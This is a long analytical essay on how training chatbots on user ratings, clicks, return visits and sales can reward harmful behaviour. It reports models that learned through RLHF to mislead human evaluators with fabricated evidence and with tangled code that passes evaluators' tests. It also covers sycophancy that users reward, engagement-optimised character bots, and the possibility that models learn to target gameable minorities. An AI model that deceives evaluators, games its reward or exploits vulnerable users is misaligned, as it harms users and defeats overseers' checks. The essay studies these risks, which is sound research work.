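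Meta and OpenAI already ran randomized tests, the hardest part of a controlled study of harm. The remaining difficulty is that serious harm is rare. Suppose a chatbot update raised the share of users showing signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07% to 0.08%. By a standard calculation, a test would need about 1.2 million users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change, or about 34,000 in each group if the share doubled to 0.14%. A small A/B test could therefore miss a change affecting tens of thousands of people, but a service with 800 million weekly users could run a large enough one. The company would still need a reliable way to recognize distress in conversations, and someone prepared to stop the test early if the results suggested harm.

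### How developers now describe their use of feedback

After the April update, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily and to treat behaviour problems, such as deception, as reasons to block a launch. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. GPT-5, released later, validated people less and challenged delusional ideas more, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and some users complained that it was cold.

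OpenAI still had a commercial incentive to increase use of ChatGPT. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, in a message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company looks at whether people return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. Two months later, Altman called for "better use of user signals", according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting cited in Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*. Futurism takes this to mean pursuing engagement even at the cost of more sycophancy. The phrase could also cover harmless uses, such as identifying answers that contain errors.

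OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, citing low use. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people, some of them deeply attached to it. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that another reason was officials' difficulty containing the model's potential for harm. In announcing the retirement, OpenAI said feedback on GPT-4o had shaped its later models, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Sets Feb. 13 Retirement for GPT-4o and Other Legacy ChatGPT Models*. This does not establish that user ratings served as a reward, because feedback can also shape a model by influencing what its designers decide to build.

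OpenAI has also used users' reactions to choose test cases. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports a May 2026 statement that the company tested GPT-5.5 Instant on difficult conversations in which users had flagged factual errors, and that it made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than its predecessor. A separate check of the facts determined whether the new model had improved, so flattering users would not raise its score.

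The same release uses more of the information ChatGPT has about each user, initially for paying subscribers on the web. This kind of personal information allowed the simulated chatbots to tell gameable users from the rest. It becomes a means of targeting only if the reward also depends on how those users react, as it does for the code editor Cursor. Cursor's users can run the code to see whether it works, but someone asking ChatGPT about a marriage or a medication usually can't check the answer before rating it.

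## Whether people respond as the simulated users do

The simulated experiments are a guide to real products only if people respond roughly as the simulated users did. This depends on whether people give good ratings to the same harmful replies, whether the replies mislead them, and whether a model can predict these responses from what they write. One of these can be true without the others. A person can enjoy praise without believing it, or believe a false claim without rating it above an honest answer, as when human shoppers gave a misleading chatbot and a more honest one almost equal ratings. Training favours a harmful reply only if people reward it, and a model can target a minority only if something in the conversation distinguishes them from other users.

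### Judging answers against the clock

The main evidence that trained models can mislead people comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training on a reward model fitted to people's judgements. The researchers trained two small models on stand-ins for human judgement, then paid people to check the models' answers from before and after training.

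One task was reading comprehension. The model chose between two answers to a question about a passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and argued for its choice. The other task was to write a Python program that solved a difficult problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's unit tests (34 on average), which run the program on a given input and check the output.

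None of the three rewards measured correctness directly:

- In one version of the reading task, the reward model had learned from people's earlier verdicts on answers and the arguments for them.
- In another version, it had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models.
- For programs, the reward was 1 for passing the two easiest unit tests and 0 otherwise. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own, and this rule imitated them.

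Thirty-five experienced readers evaluated the answers to questions about passages. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience evaluated the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model had produced an answer. Each group judged both versions on 250 questions.

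### More approval without more right answers

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it made people more likely to approve their answers:

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier verdicts | 6.0 points | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
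| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

These figures also indicate which answers received the extra approval. Accepting one more wrong answer raises approval and the error rate equally, whereas accepting one more right answer lowers the error rate. For programs, approval and errors both rose by about 14 points, so if correctness stayed constant, nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. In the first version of the reading task, errors rose far more than approval. By the same arithmetic, evaluators accepted about 11 more wrong answers and rejected about 5 more right ones per 100. Their final error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance, although Wen and colleagues counted "not sure" as a rejection, which adds some errors.

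Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more errors with the trained model, so a few gullible evaluators do not explain the result. Lower effort doesn't explain it either, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

In the reading task, the untrained model's arguments were often contradictory or cited irrelevant evidence. The trained model's arguments consistently supported one answer and included more plausible fabricated evidence. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about open-access publishing because of fabricated statistics in the trained model's argument. The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students had to rely on their own tests. One such program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official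 ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clearer layout made the mistake easy to find.

The researchers also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. These models got more answers right, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests the other models learned to mislead because of flaws in their reward, and not simply because of reinforcement learning.

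### The missing passages

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report serious problems they found when they tried to build on this work. (Carroll is also an author of the simulated thumbs-up experiments.) During training, the code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 89% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model never received the passage. So the model being trained usually could not work out the right answer, the reward model could not recognize it, and training could improve little except how convincing the argument sounded.

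Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version with the full passage available to both models. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts longer texts, and asked for the reasoning before the answer. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%. In a further run, they shortened the passage again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose.

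Chandna and colleagues' last run doesn't support their claim that the missing text "entirely" explains the original pattern. The text was missing in that run too, but accuracy no longer fell, so the new model or the new prompts must have made a difference. They also use a stricter test than Wen and colleagues, who required only that approval rise faster than correctness. They reran only one of the three settings, without human evaluators, because each run took eight powerful graphics processors about three days.

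The programming result is more reliable. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect.

Chandna and colleagues published a response from Wen and colleagues with the forum version of their critique. In it, Wen and colleagues said they had intended the flaws in the reward but not the deception of human evaluators, which nobody had prompted or explicitly rewarded. They said that hiding the passage from the reward model imitated people who have no time to check a long article, and that many companies with less computing power than the largest labs also shorten their training texts. Chandna and colleagues reply that the paper mentions neither choice, and that the earlier study it imitated had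 given its judges a tool for checking quotations. A reader commenting on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another posting of the critique, added that the paper presents its set-up as ordinary practice and that other researchers cite it that way.

The critics are right that the reading task is weak evidence about ordinary training, where a developer would make sure that the model could find the answer. It is better evidence about whether people respond as simulated users do. The reward model could not see the passage and the human evaluators could, yet the arguments the model learned to use on the reward model also convinced more of the evaluators. Tactics learned on a crude substitute for people can therefore work on people who know more. Many real users are closer to the reward model's position, since someone who asks a chatbot to summarize a contract may never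 read the contract. The effect would probably be smaller if the model could find right answers and earned a higher reward for them, because honesty was rarely rewarded in this task.

### How much people reward flattery

Wen and colleagues' evaluators were trying to find the truth. Most chatbot users haven't been asked to do that, and in personal matters they may prefer to hear that they are right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Cheng and colleagues, examined how this preference affects people's judgement.

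In one experiment, 804 people imagined they had written a Reddit post about a dispute. Other Reddit users had blamed the writer, and the participants read a chatbot's reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with those users. In another, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, which was instructed to treat their conduct as either justified or unjustified.

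On a seven-point scale, people who got the flattering reply rated themselves as more in the right, by 2.04 points in the imagined disputes and 1.04 in their own. They were also less willing to apologize or make amends, by 1.45 and 0.49 points respectively. In both experiments, they said they were about 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions. Participants called the flattering model objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one, so many apparently mistook agreement for an independent assessment.

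The flattering replies therefore changed people's judgement and earned better ratings. But neither experiment included a neutral chatbot. The comparison model in the live chats was told to find the user's behaviour unacceptable, so the difference combines the effects of flattery and criticism. A balanced reply that acknowledged the user's side and then explained the other person's might have been rated as highly as the flattering one. Participants only predicted that they would return, and the researchers chose conflicts with fairly low stakes. The version Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026 reports three experiments with 2,405 participants and again finds less willingness to repair the relationship after a single conversation.

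The preference was also moderate. In the live chats, flattering conversations scored 0.46 points higher for quality. The published confidence interval implies a standard deviation of roughly 1.4 points for individual ratings, so a randomly chosen flattering conversation would outscore a randomly chosen critical one about 59% of the time. The simulated therapy users' average rating, by contrast, doubled once the chatbot had learned to indulge them. Training can amplify a moderate preference if it is consistent, but a competing reward for accuracy would outweigh it more easily than it would outweigh the simulated users' stronger preference.

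A single conversation also can't show what months of flattery do to someone's wellbeing. The 20-session experiment with relationship-seeking models came closer to ordinary use. Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Manipulate*, showed 120 people neutral and manipulative replies and followed them for a week. Appeals to authority scored 0.58 on their vulnerability index, compared with 0.22 for neutral replies.

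The study deserves little weight. It recruited participants through academic mailing lists and professional communities, and measured them with indices the researchers had devised. Its measure of how long manipulation lasts was 0.32 after a week even for the neutral replies, which contained no manipulation. It also reports the correlation between manipulation strength and vulnerability as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another.

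### Differences between subjects and countries

Even an accurate average would not apply everywhere. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran their nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with participants in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant stated a view on a scale from 0 to 100 and then discussed the topic with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. In one group, the model had a hidden goal and was told to use particular manipulative techniques. In another, it had the same kind of goal but was told not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A control group read cards that also favoured one side. Afterwards, participants stated their view again and decided whether to act on it, first in principle and then with money.

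The model's influence differed significantly between topics and between countries. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that a result from one region may not hold in another, and that developers should test a model on the topics people will use it for. Their measure counts any change of view, so some of the influence may have come from fair arguments.

This means that no single level of persuadability is correct for simulated users. A simulated investor that responds as Americans do may predict the responses of Indian investors poorly, and those of Indian patients even worse. A company that trained one model on feedback from several countries would average over these differences, unless the model learned to infer a user's country from their language and adapt.

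It is also unclear how much a model gains from knowing whom it is talking to. Akbulut and colleagues cite two studies with different results. In a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while in a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, personalization had only small effects. Both studies concern how persuasive a message is, whereas the simulated therapy chatbot needed to know only which users would reward indulgence.

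### How closely models imitate people's judgements

The training experiments include a few direct comparisons between simulated users and people. Simulated shoppers usually agreed with people about which shop had served them better, and people preferred sales text from the trained models in 56.2% of choices, close to the simulated figure. Both comparisons covered only which option people would choose, so they don't show whether simulated users would have the same regrets as people.

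Wen and colleagues' programming task allows a more exact check because its stand-in for a human judge was a simple rule based on whether a program passed the two easiest tests. The rule's verdict on a program had a correlation of 0.59 with a person's. Two people's verdicts had a correlation of 0.63, so the rule predicted a person's verdict almost as well as another person did.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because individual verdicts vary a lot. If each verdict combines a shared judgement with some individual variation, even a perfect measure of the shared judgement would correlate at only √0.63, or 0.79, with one person's verdict. The rule's correlation with the shared judgement is then 0.59/0.79, or about 0.74, so it leaves much of that judgement unexplained. True correctness correlated at 0.49 with individual verdicts, which implies 0.62 with the shared judgement. Training on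 many people's ratings mostly follows the judgement they share, which here correlated more strongly with passing two easy tests than with being right.

Language models also tend to side with the person telling the story. Cheng and colleagues compared advice from 11 models with advice from people and found that the models endorsed the user's actions about 50% more often. For 2,000 Reddit posts whose top comment blamed the writer, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases. But the models had to choose between two verdicts, so guessing would have given 50%, and the researchers included no posts in which the commenters had sided with the writer. The 51% could therefore reflect poor judgement as easily as leniency. The comparison of general advice is better evidence that the models are too agreeable.

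These models were giving advice, and a model that plays a user may behave differently. The finding applies more directly to the models used as judges. In several experiments, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini classified which transcripts were harmful, and a judge that tends to excuse the user would miss some of the harm in replies that also excuse the user.

### Simulated users built from real records

Most simulated users follow a written description of what they like, but a model can instead learn from records of what people did. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*. Several of them work at ByteDance, and their data came from a Chinese short-video platform. They selected 435,000 examples, each with a history of 150 steps, from 636 million reactions by 2.5 million users. They then trained a model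 to read a person's history and predict whether that person would like, share, save or dislike a new video, and what comment they might leave.

The researchers then froze this simulator and used its predictions as a reward for training a small recommender. For each history, the recommender proposed several items, and training reinforced those with the highest predicted ratings. Real users cannot rate several items from the same starting state, because seeing one item changes the state in which they see the next. Li and colleagues report that the simulator's rewards also helped with English-language shopping and local reviews, and that the small recommender matched or beat much larger models.

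A simulator trained on records learns only from reactions to videos that the platform chose to show, so its predictions about anything very different are extrapolations. The researchers also balanced their sample and one of their main tests across types of reaction, so a good score on that test would not show that the simulator reacts as rarely as people do.

Making such a simulator more accurate would not make it a safer source of reward. If some viewers respond to content that is bad for them, an accurate simulator will reproduce their responses, and a model trained on it can learn to exploit those responses before any real person has seen the result.

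### Errors that exaggerate steering and errors that hide it

Simulated users probably make steering look easier than it would be with people. They rate more consistently than people do, and in most of the experiments they cannot check a claim against outside knowledge. A chatbot can also learn tricks that work only on a particular language model and would fail with people. Wen and colleagues tested for this and found that most of what the models had learned was not specific to one language model.

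Other errors have the opposite effect. A language model reads every reply in full and with equal attention, which a person with three minutes to read a long article does not do. Simulated users in short experiments do not get lonely, grow attached to a chatbot or come to rely on it for decisions. Companies also train these models to avoid harmful content, which may make them less likely to play someone who is grateful for encouragement to relapse.

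An overly agreeable simulated user can bias an experiment in either direction. If it believes whatever the chatbot tells it, the experiment will exaggerate deception. But if it also rates every reply highly, the experiment will understate the incentive to mislead, because training depends on the difference between ratings. For example, if the user rates both an honest reply and a flattering one 9, training doesn't favor flattery.

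Excessive uniformity among simulated users matters most for targeting, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a harmful reply lowers people's ratings by 2 points on average, compared with an honest reply, and that this change has a standard deviation of 1 point across people. If the changes are normally distributed, about 2.3% of people would rate the harmful reply higher, and these are the people worth targeting. Simulated users with the same average change but half the standard deviation would include only about 3 such people in 100,000.

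Researchers can avoid this by including gameable users in the simulated population, as in the therapy experiment, where 2% of users were gameable. Such an experiment shows what a model does when these users exist, but not how common they are among real people, because the researchers chose the percentage.

### The share of real users who are gameable

Nobody appears to have measured this share. Estimates of how many people are vulnerable can't substitute for a measurement, partly because someone with no diagnosis may reward a harmful reply when they're having a bad evening.

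Wen and colleagues hired 45 experienced readers and removed 10 after a practice round, some for very low accuracy and especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued. The paper doesn't say how many were removed for blind agreement, so up to 22% of the group may have been unusually easy to convince, even though readers earned more for being right. The main results leave these people out, so they probably understate how often an ordinary group would accept wrong answers.

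Cheng and colleagues tested whether traits such as age, gender, personality and attitudes to AI made people more susceptible to flattery. None significantly changed its effect, and they conclude that anyone can be susceptible. This is reasonable evidence against a large difference between common groups, but it cannot rule out a small group that reacts strongly. In a sample of 800, a group making up 2% would be 16 people, about 8 of whom would have talked to each version of the chatbot. Given how much ratings varied, the researchers could have reliably detected such a group only if they had measured the trait that defined it and flattery had raised its ratings by about two points more than everyone else's.

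As with the rise in hearts at Meta, we can't tell from the average preference for flattery what share of people prefer it. A difference of 0.46 points could mean that everyone rates flattery slightly higher, or that a tenth of people rate it 4.6 points higher and the rest are indifferent. Training would favour mild flattery for everybody in the first case and, if the model could recognize the people who like it, heavy flattery for a few in the second.

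To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to ask the same people to rate many replies. Suppose each person rates ten honest and ten flattering replies, and a person's ratings vary by about 1.4 points from one reply to the next. The difference between a person's two averages then has a standard error of about 0.63 points. Suppose 200 people in a sample of 10,000 prefer flattery by 2 points and the others have no preference. If the researchers flag anyone who rates flattering replies higher by more than two standard errors, they would flag about 177 of the 200 people who prefer flattery, along with about 223 people who don't.

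More than half of the flagged people would be false alarms, so a flag would be weak evidence about any one person. But the researchers could still calculate how many people would be flagged by chance alone, subtract that number from the total, and estimate the share at 2%, give or take about half a percentage point.

Such a study could safely use flattery about essays or everyday quarrels, but not advice to take heroin, and people who enjoy praise for an essay may not want encouragement to relapse. Influence also varied by topic in Akbulut and colleagues' studies, so gameability is probably better treated as depending on both the person and the kind of conversation than as a fixed trait.

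Companies could study riskier subjects without exposing anyone to new harm by using conversations they already hold. An independent judge would mark which replies were indulgent, and the company would compare each user's ratings of those replies with the same user's ratings of franker ones. The main obstacle is that few people leave ratings. At Meta's rate of one heart per thousand replies, a user would need to receive about 10,000 replies to leave ten hearts. The method would therefore mostly describe the small group who react often, who may be easier to please than other users.

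A company could use the same records to test whether gameable users are recognizable. It could train a model to predict, from a conversation up to a given reply, whether the user would prefer indulgence, then test it on people whose data it had not seen. The results would show whether real conversations contain cues strong enough for a model to gain by targeting a small minority. A simulator like Li and colleagues' already does something similar when it predicts one person's reaction to the next video from 150 past steps.

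## Clicks, return visits and other rewards that arrive late

A company can also train a language model on what people do after reading its output, or use those later actions to decide which version of a model to keep. Published examples involve clicks on advertisements, purchases and return visits. In most of them the reward comes quickly, and the company uses the later outcome only to check whether a new version worked. The clearest exception is a model trained on car sales that took up to 30 days, but that model chooses which customers to call and doesn't talk to them.

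### Advertising text trained on clicks

Meta offers advertisers a tool in which a language model suggests variations on text they enter, and they pick up to five to run. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained the model on clicks.

The data came from advertisers who had tested several texts with the same image and audience, so any real difference in clicks came from the wording. Jiang and colleagues turned these trials into about 7 million pairs of texts and trained a reward model to predict which text in each pair got more clicks per view. It predicted correctly for about 57% of new pairs, partly because clicks are noisy. If two texts have true click rates of 3.1% and 3.3% and each gets 2,000 views, the minimum in this dataset, their observed click rates will be in the wrong order about 36%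 of the time.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a seven-billion-parameter model to write texts with a high predicted score. After too many training steps, the texts became irrelevant or repetitive even though the score kept rising. The researchers therefore stopped training at an earlier point, which they chose using a second reward model and a small number of human judgements.

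In a ten-week test from February to April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either this model or one that had only learned to imitate a set of curated ads. Advertisers with the click-trained model got 6.7% more clicks per view (roughly 3.3% against 3.1%, p = 0.03). They also created 18.5% more variations of their ad text. Meta's system favours the variations that perform best, so some of the increase in clicks may have come from having more variations to choose from.

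The main results measure clicks, views and the number of ads, but not whether the texts became less accurate. Advertisers had to approve each text, which should catch some false claims about their products, though they also benefit from the clicks. A click shows only that the reader wanted to see more. The researchers consider purchases the real goal but found them too rare to train on.

### Choosing chatbots that bring people back

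Chai Research, the company in one of the real cases that Williams and colleagues discuss, runs an app on which people chat with invented characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to get more users to return. Without retraining the chatbot, the researchers had it write four replies to each message and used a small reward model to pick the one to send.

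Return visits would have been a slow and expensive label for that reward model. To measure 30-day retention, the company must run a chatbot for 30 days and keep each user on the same one throughout. The researchers therefore used two reactions available during the conversation: whether the user wrote again, and whether they asked for a different reply. They then measured retention in a 30-day test, with these results compared with using no reward model:

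| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes again | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

All three versions brought more people back, so the quick reactions gave some information about retention. But if Chai had chosen by conversation length, it would have picked the version with the smallest gain in retention. Irvine and colleagues obscure this in their abstract by saying that a 70% increase in conversation length translates into the 30% rise in retention, although the version with that rise lengthened conversations by only 16.8%. They did not measure whether the replies were harmful or how users fared.

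Meta has since made this kind of selection routine. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Most of the reward came from annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. Signals from real users stayed noisy despite heavy filtering. In the end the researchers used only two, and only to select training examples: predictions of whether the user would write again within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up.

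For each version released after the public launch, a seven-day live test measured how regularly people used the characters and how much active users used them. Seven of the eight versions improved on both measures, by up to 8.8% for regularity and 19.4% for amount.

The twelfth version was the exception. Active users used it 2.9% less, even though the reward model preferred its replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, an unusually high figure. Its replies also contained far more emojis than those of most earlier versions. The fault didn't show up in the quick reward, and it showed up in the later measurement only because it made people use the product less. The same test would have counted a version that made people depend on a character as an improvement.

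### Models trained on sales

Purchases are closer than clicks to what a business wants. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) describes Javo, a sales chatbot fine-tuned on 4.6 million commercial conversations. It also learned from 190,000 pairs of seller messages sent at similar points in different conversations. In each pair, the preferred message came before progress, such as a booking or a stated intention to buy, and the other came before the customer stalled or left. Another 34,000 examples taught it to stay within a shop's policies and product data.

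In a live test from May to September 2026, about 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites each got Javo, GPT-5.2 (a general-purpose model) in the same interface, no chatbot or, on some sites, human staff. Revenue per visitor, after refunds and cancellations, was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no chatbot. Among visitors who chatted, the share who bought something or became a sales lead was 21.6% higher with Javo than with GPT-5.2.

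Tannenbaum checked for pressure and inaccuracy. Auditors read a random sample of 2,000 conversations per model and found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's messages and 0.56% of GPT-5.2's. They found pressure tactics such as false urgency in 0.01% and 0.05%, respectively. Javo's sample probably contained about 8,000 messages, so 0.01% is about one message, which is too few to compare the models on pressure tactics. Returns, cancellations and complaints were slightly less common than without a chatbot.

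These results need independent confirmation. Tannenbaum founded the company that sells Javo and reports no outside statistical review or study registration. The paper also gives two different margins, 10% and 7%, for how far Javo could fall short of human staff and still count as their equal.

Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher than with no chatbot but 16.9% higher than with GPT-5.2, which would mean GPT-5.2 lowered revenue by about 6%. Only 8% of visitors chatted, and the choice of model could affect only them. Assuming equal order values, these visitors would have to account for 78% of revenue for a 21.6% advantage among them to produce a 16.9% advantage overall.

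When Tannenbaum trained Javo without the examples about shop policy and product data, its sales score with simulated customers rose slightly, from 7.01 to 7.13 out of 10. But its success rate on a retail test that requires following shop policy fell from 73% to 58%, below the 65% of the model it started from. If these figures are right, training on progress towards a sale made the model worse at following shop policy, and the omitted examples corrected this.

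Zhang (2026), in *SalesLoop*, used an outcome that really does arrive late. An electric-car maker has far more potential customers than its salespeople can call promptly, so a small language model reads past sales conversations and ranks the customers. Each month it learns from who committed to buy within 30 days. A customer who does not buy earns the model nothing, and one who does earns it

1/log₂(rank + 1) × (1 − days/30).

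The reward is 0.9 if the model ranks a customer first and the customer buys after three days. It would be 0.09 if the model had ranked the same customer 1,000th, and it is zero for a purchase on day 30. Salespeople put more effort into customers near the top of the list, and the formula gives more credit for sales to them, so early rankings may tend to reinforce themselves.

In a 160-day test with 280 salespeople, those whose model was updated made 4.7% more sales in one province and 8.7% more in another than colleagues whose model never changed. Zhang attributes the gains to learning that builds up month by month, but two details cast doubt on that explanation. The groups began with the same model in late December, and the first 30-day outcomes would not have been complete until late January. Yet in one province, the group assigned to the updated model was already 12.5% ahead for January.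 The paper also reports that the model scored the same on historical data after four rounds of learning as after one.

Some companies reward models for quick reactions, such as clicks, and use purchases to check the results. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a model that suggests searches on the homepage of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, and learns daily from clicks. In a 30-day live test, orders rose by 10.3% and 7-day retention by 3.7%.

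The systems described in most detail differ in how long the reward took and in what their developers checked:

| System | What earned the reward | Latest outcome measured | Check on accuracy, pressure or harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's advertising text | Clicks on earlier ads | Clicks over 10 weeks | None in the main results |
| Chai's chatbots | Reactions during the conversation | Return visit on day 30 | None in the main results |
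| Meta's characters | Annotators' choices | Use over 7 days | Safety screening, refusals, tone |
| Javo | Progress towards a sale | Refunds up to 30 days after the test | Claims, pressure tactics, returns, complaints |
| SalesLoop | Purchase within 30 days | Purchase within 30 days | None in the main results |

Jiang and colleagues at Meta suggest extending their method to teaching materials, with students' test scores as the reward, and to public campaigns on subjects such as vaccination. These outcomes would arrive later than a click and depend on much more than the text.

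### What delay does to the signal

Many things besides a chatbot's reply can affect an outcome that arrives late. Someone may stop using a chatbot because the school term has ended, and a car buyer's decision also depends on the price, the bank and the salesperson. Han and colleagues, who trained Meta's chatbot on heart emojis, considered return visits much harder to model.

Hearts were correlated with return visits. Han and colleagues found that people whose share of hearted replies on their first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. For the same difference in thumbs-up ratings the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down ratings 7% lower. But ten percentage points is a very large difference when only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. Training on hearts raised that rate by at most 0.03 percentage points. Even if hearts caused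 people to return, which a correlation cannot establish, an increase of that size would raise the odds of returning by only about 0.02%.

The developer also has to divide the credit for a late outcome among many messages. Irvine and colleagues blamed the last one or two replies before a user left, and Tannenbaum credited the message that came before some progress towards a sale. Rules like these can reward a reply for its timing, as hearts did with goodbyes. For example, a question about the delivery address often comes just before a purchase but doesn't cause it. Tannenbaum compared messages sent at similar points in different conversations, which should reduce this error.

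By the time a result arrives, the company may have replaced the model that produced it. Meta released eight versions of its characters in about nine months, so a result that took two months to arrive would usually come from a version no longer in use. Nie and colleagues tested how much this matters by training the same model on prompts from conversations with either the newest version or older ones. Active users used the model trained on newer prompts 10.6% more than the one trained on older prompts, and people used it 1.6% more regularly.

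Their reward models also lost accuracy quickly. One trained on annotators' choices up to late September 2024 predicted 72.5% of the choices in that month's data but only 57.2% of those in the next batch, from mid-October. Some of what a reward model learns would presumably stay accurate for longer, since a user who likes flattery from one version will probably like it from the next.

Li and colleagues argue for training on a simulator because they consider real feedback slow and risky, but their simulator predicts immediate reactions, not what happens to a person a month later.

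Williams and colleagues ran the closest test of a longer horizon with a chatbot when they also tried conversations of up to 10 turns in their simulated thumbs-up experiments. Training was unstable, and harm did not increase significantly. This is only weak evidence that longer horizons are safe, because the instability may have kept the chatbot from learning strategies that would have increased its reward. Ten turns also fit into a single sitting, which leaves little time for a person's habits or wants to change.

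### How many users a late outcome needs

Noise protects users less as a product grows. The following arithmetic, which comes from none of these papers, gives a rough idea of how large a product would have to be. To have about an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a test with two groups needs approximately

n = 16 × variance/effect²

users in each group. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

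Suppose the outcome is whether people still subscribe after a month, and a certain style of reply raises that chance by 10 percentage points for 2% of users and does nothing for the others. If nothing identifies these 2%, a test has to include everyone. The average effect is then 0.2 points, and each group needs 16 × 0.25/0.002² = 1,000,000 users. If something identifies them, a test on them alone needs 16 × 0.25/0.1² = 400 per group, which a product would find among 20,000 users.

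A good cue therefore reduces the number of users needed by a factor of 50. Even with a perfect cue, though, a test with groups of 10,000, the minimum size in Chai's retention tests, would have only about an even chance of detecting the effect, because each group would contain 200 of the affected users.

Tests on large products can detect much smaller changes. *SERM* (2026) reports that a new model for judging search results raised 14-day retention by 0.0359% (p = 0.03). *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports a 0.021% rise in weekly retention on the Chinese video app Kuaishou, and describes even 0.02% as highly significant at that scale. The Kuaishou system is a recommender, not a language model. Both figures are well below the average effect of 0.2 points in the example. A company with tests this sensitive could select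 a chatbot for its effect on 2% of users without knowing who they were or how it had affected them.

The same rule suggests why companies use late outcomes more readily to compare whole versions than to score individual replies. Suppose a user gets 100 flattering replies in a month, each reply raises the chance of renewal by 0.1 percentage points, and these effects add up. Comparing a version that always flatters with one that never does would then require detecting a 10-point difference, which takes 400 users per group. Detecting the effect of a single reply would take 4 million per group. Training would need fewer because it can pool similar replies, but it starts from a much weaker signal.

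Rare outcomes are even harder to measure, which is why Meta trained its advertising model on clicks. If one click in 20 led to a purchase, detecting a 6.7% increase in purchases would take about 20 times as many views as detecting a 6.7% increase in clicks.

### Honest and dishonest ways to earn a late reward

A reward based on a late outcome can penalize a lie that the user has discovered by then. The simulated-hindsight experiment supports this for shopping advice, but none of the live tests described here compared whether early or late rewards produced more honest models. With real outcomes, the benefit also depends on how many people discover the lie and how they respond.

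Suppose a shop trains its chatbot on sales minus returns. A false claim about battery life brings in ten extra buyers, and four of them return the product. The reward still rises by six sales. Waiting longer to calculate the reward would help if more buyers noticed the claim was false, or if disappointed buyers stopped shopping there and the reward counted the lost sales.

A late reward can also favour changing what people want, as in the two-step example with items A and B. Simulated recommenders learned to do this, but for language models trained on real outcomes it has been argued and not demonstrated. Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot learned to change simulated users' choices, but it learned this from immediate ratings.

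A model could also influence how the result is recorded. Cursor's coding model did something similar with its invalid tool calls, but its feedback arrived within an hour. For outcomes that take weeks, the concern is theoretical. A health assistant rewarded for its users' own reports of their symptoms could persuade them, over many conversations, that they felt better. A laboratory result or an exam that someone else marks would be harder to influence.

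Even an accurate measurement can reward a model for ending up with users who are easier to get results from. Zhang argues that past sales records have this flaw, because whether a customer buys depends partly on the salesperson's effort. A model trained on such records may favour people who answer the phone over people who are more likely to want a car but need more persuading. Zhang's test did not isolate this effect, but recommenders in a simulation by Krueger and colleagues changed their mix of readers.

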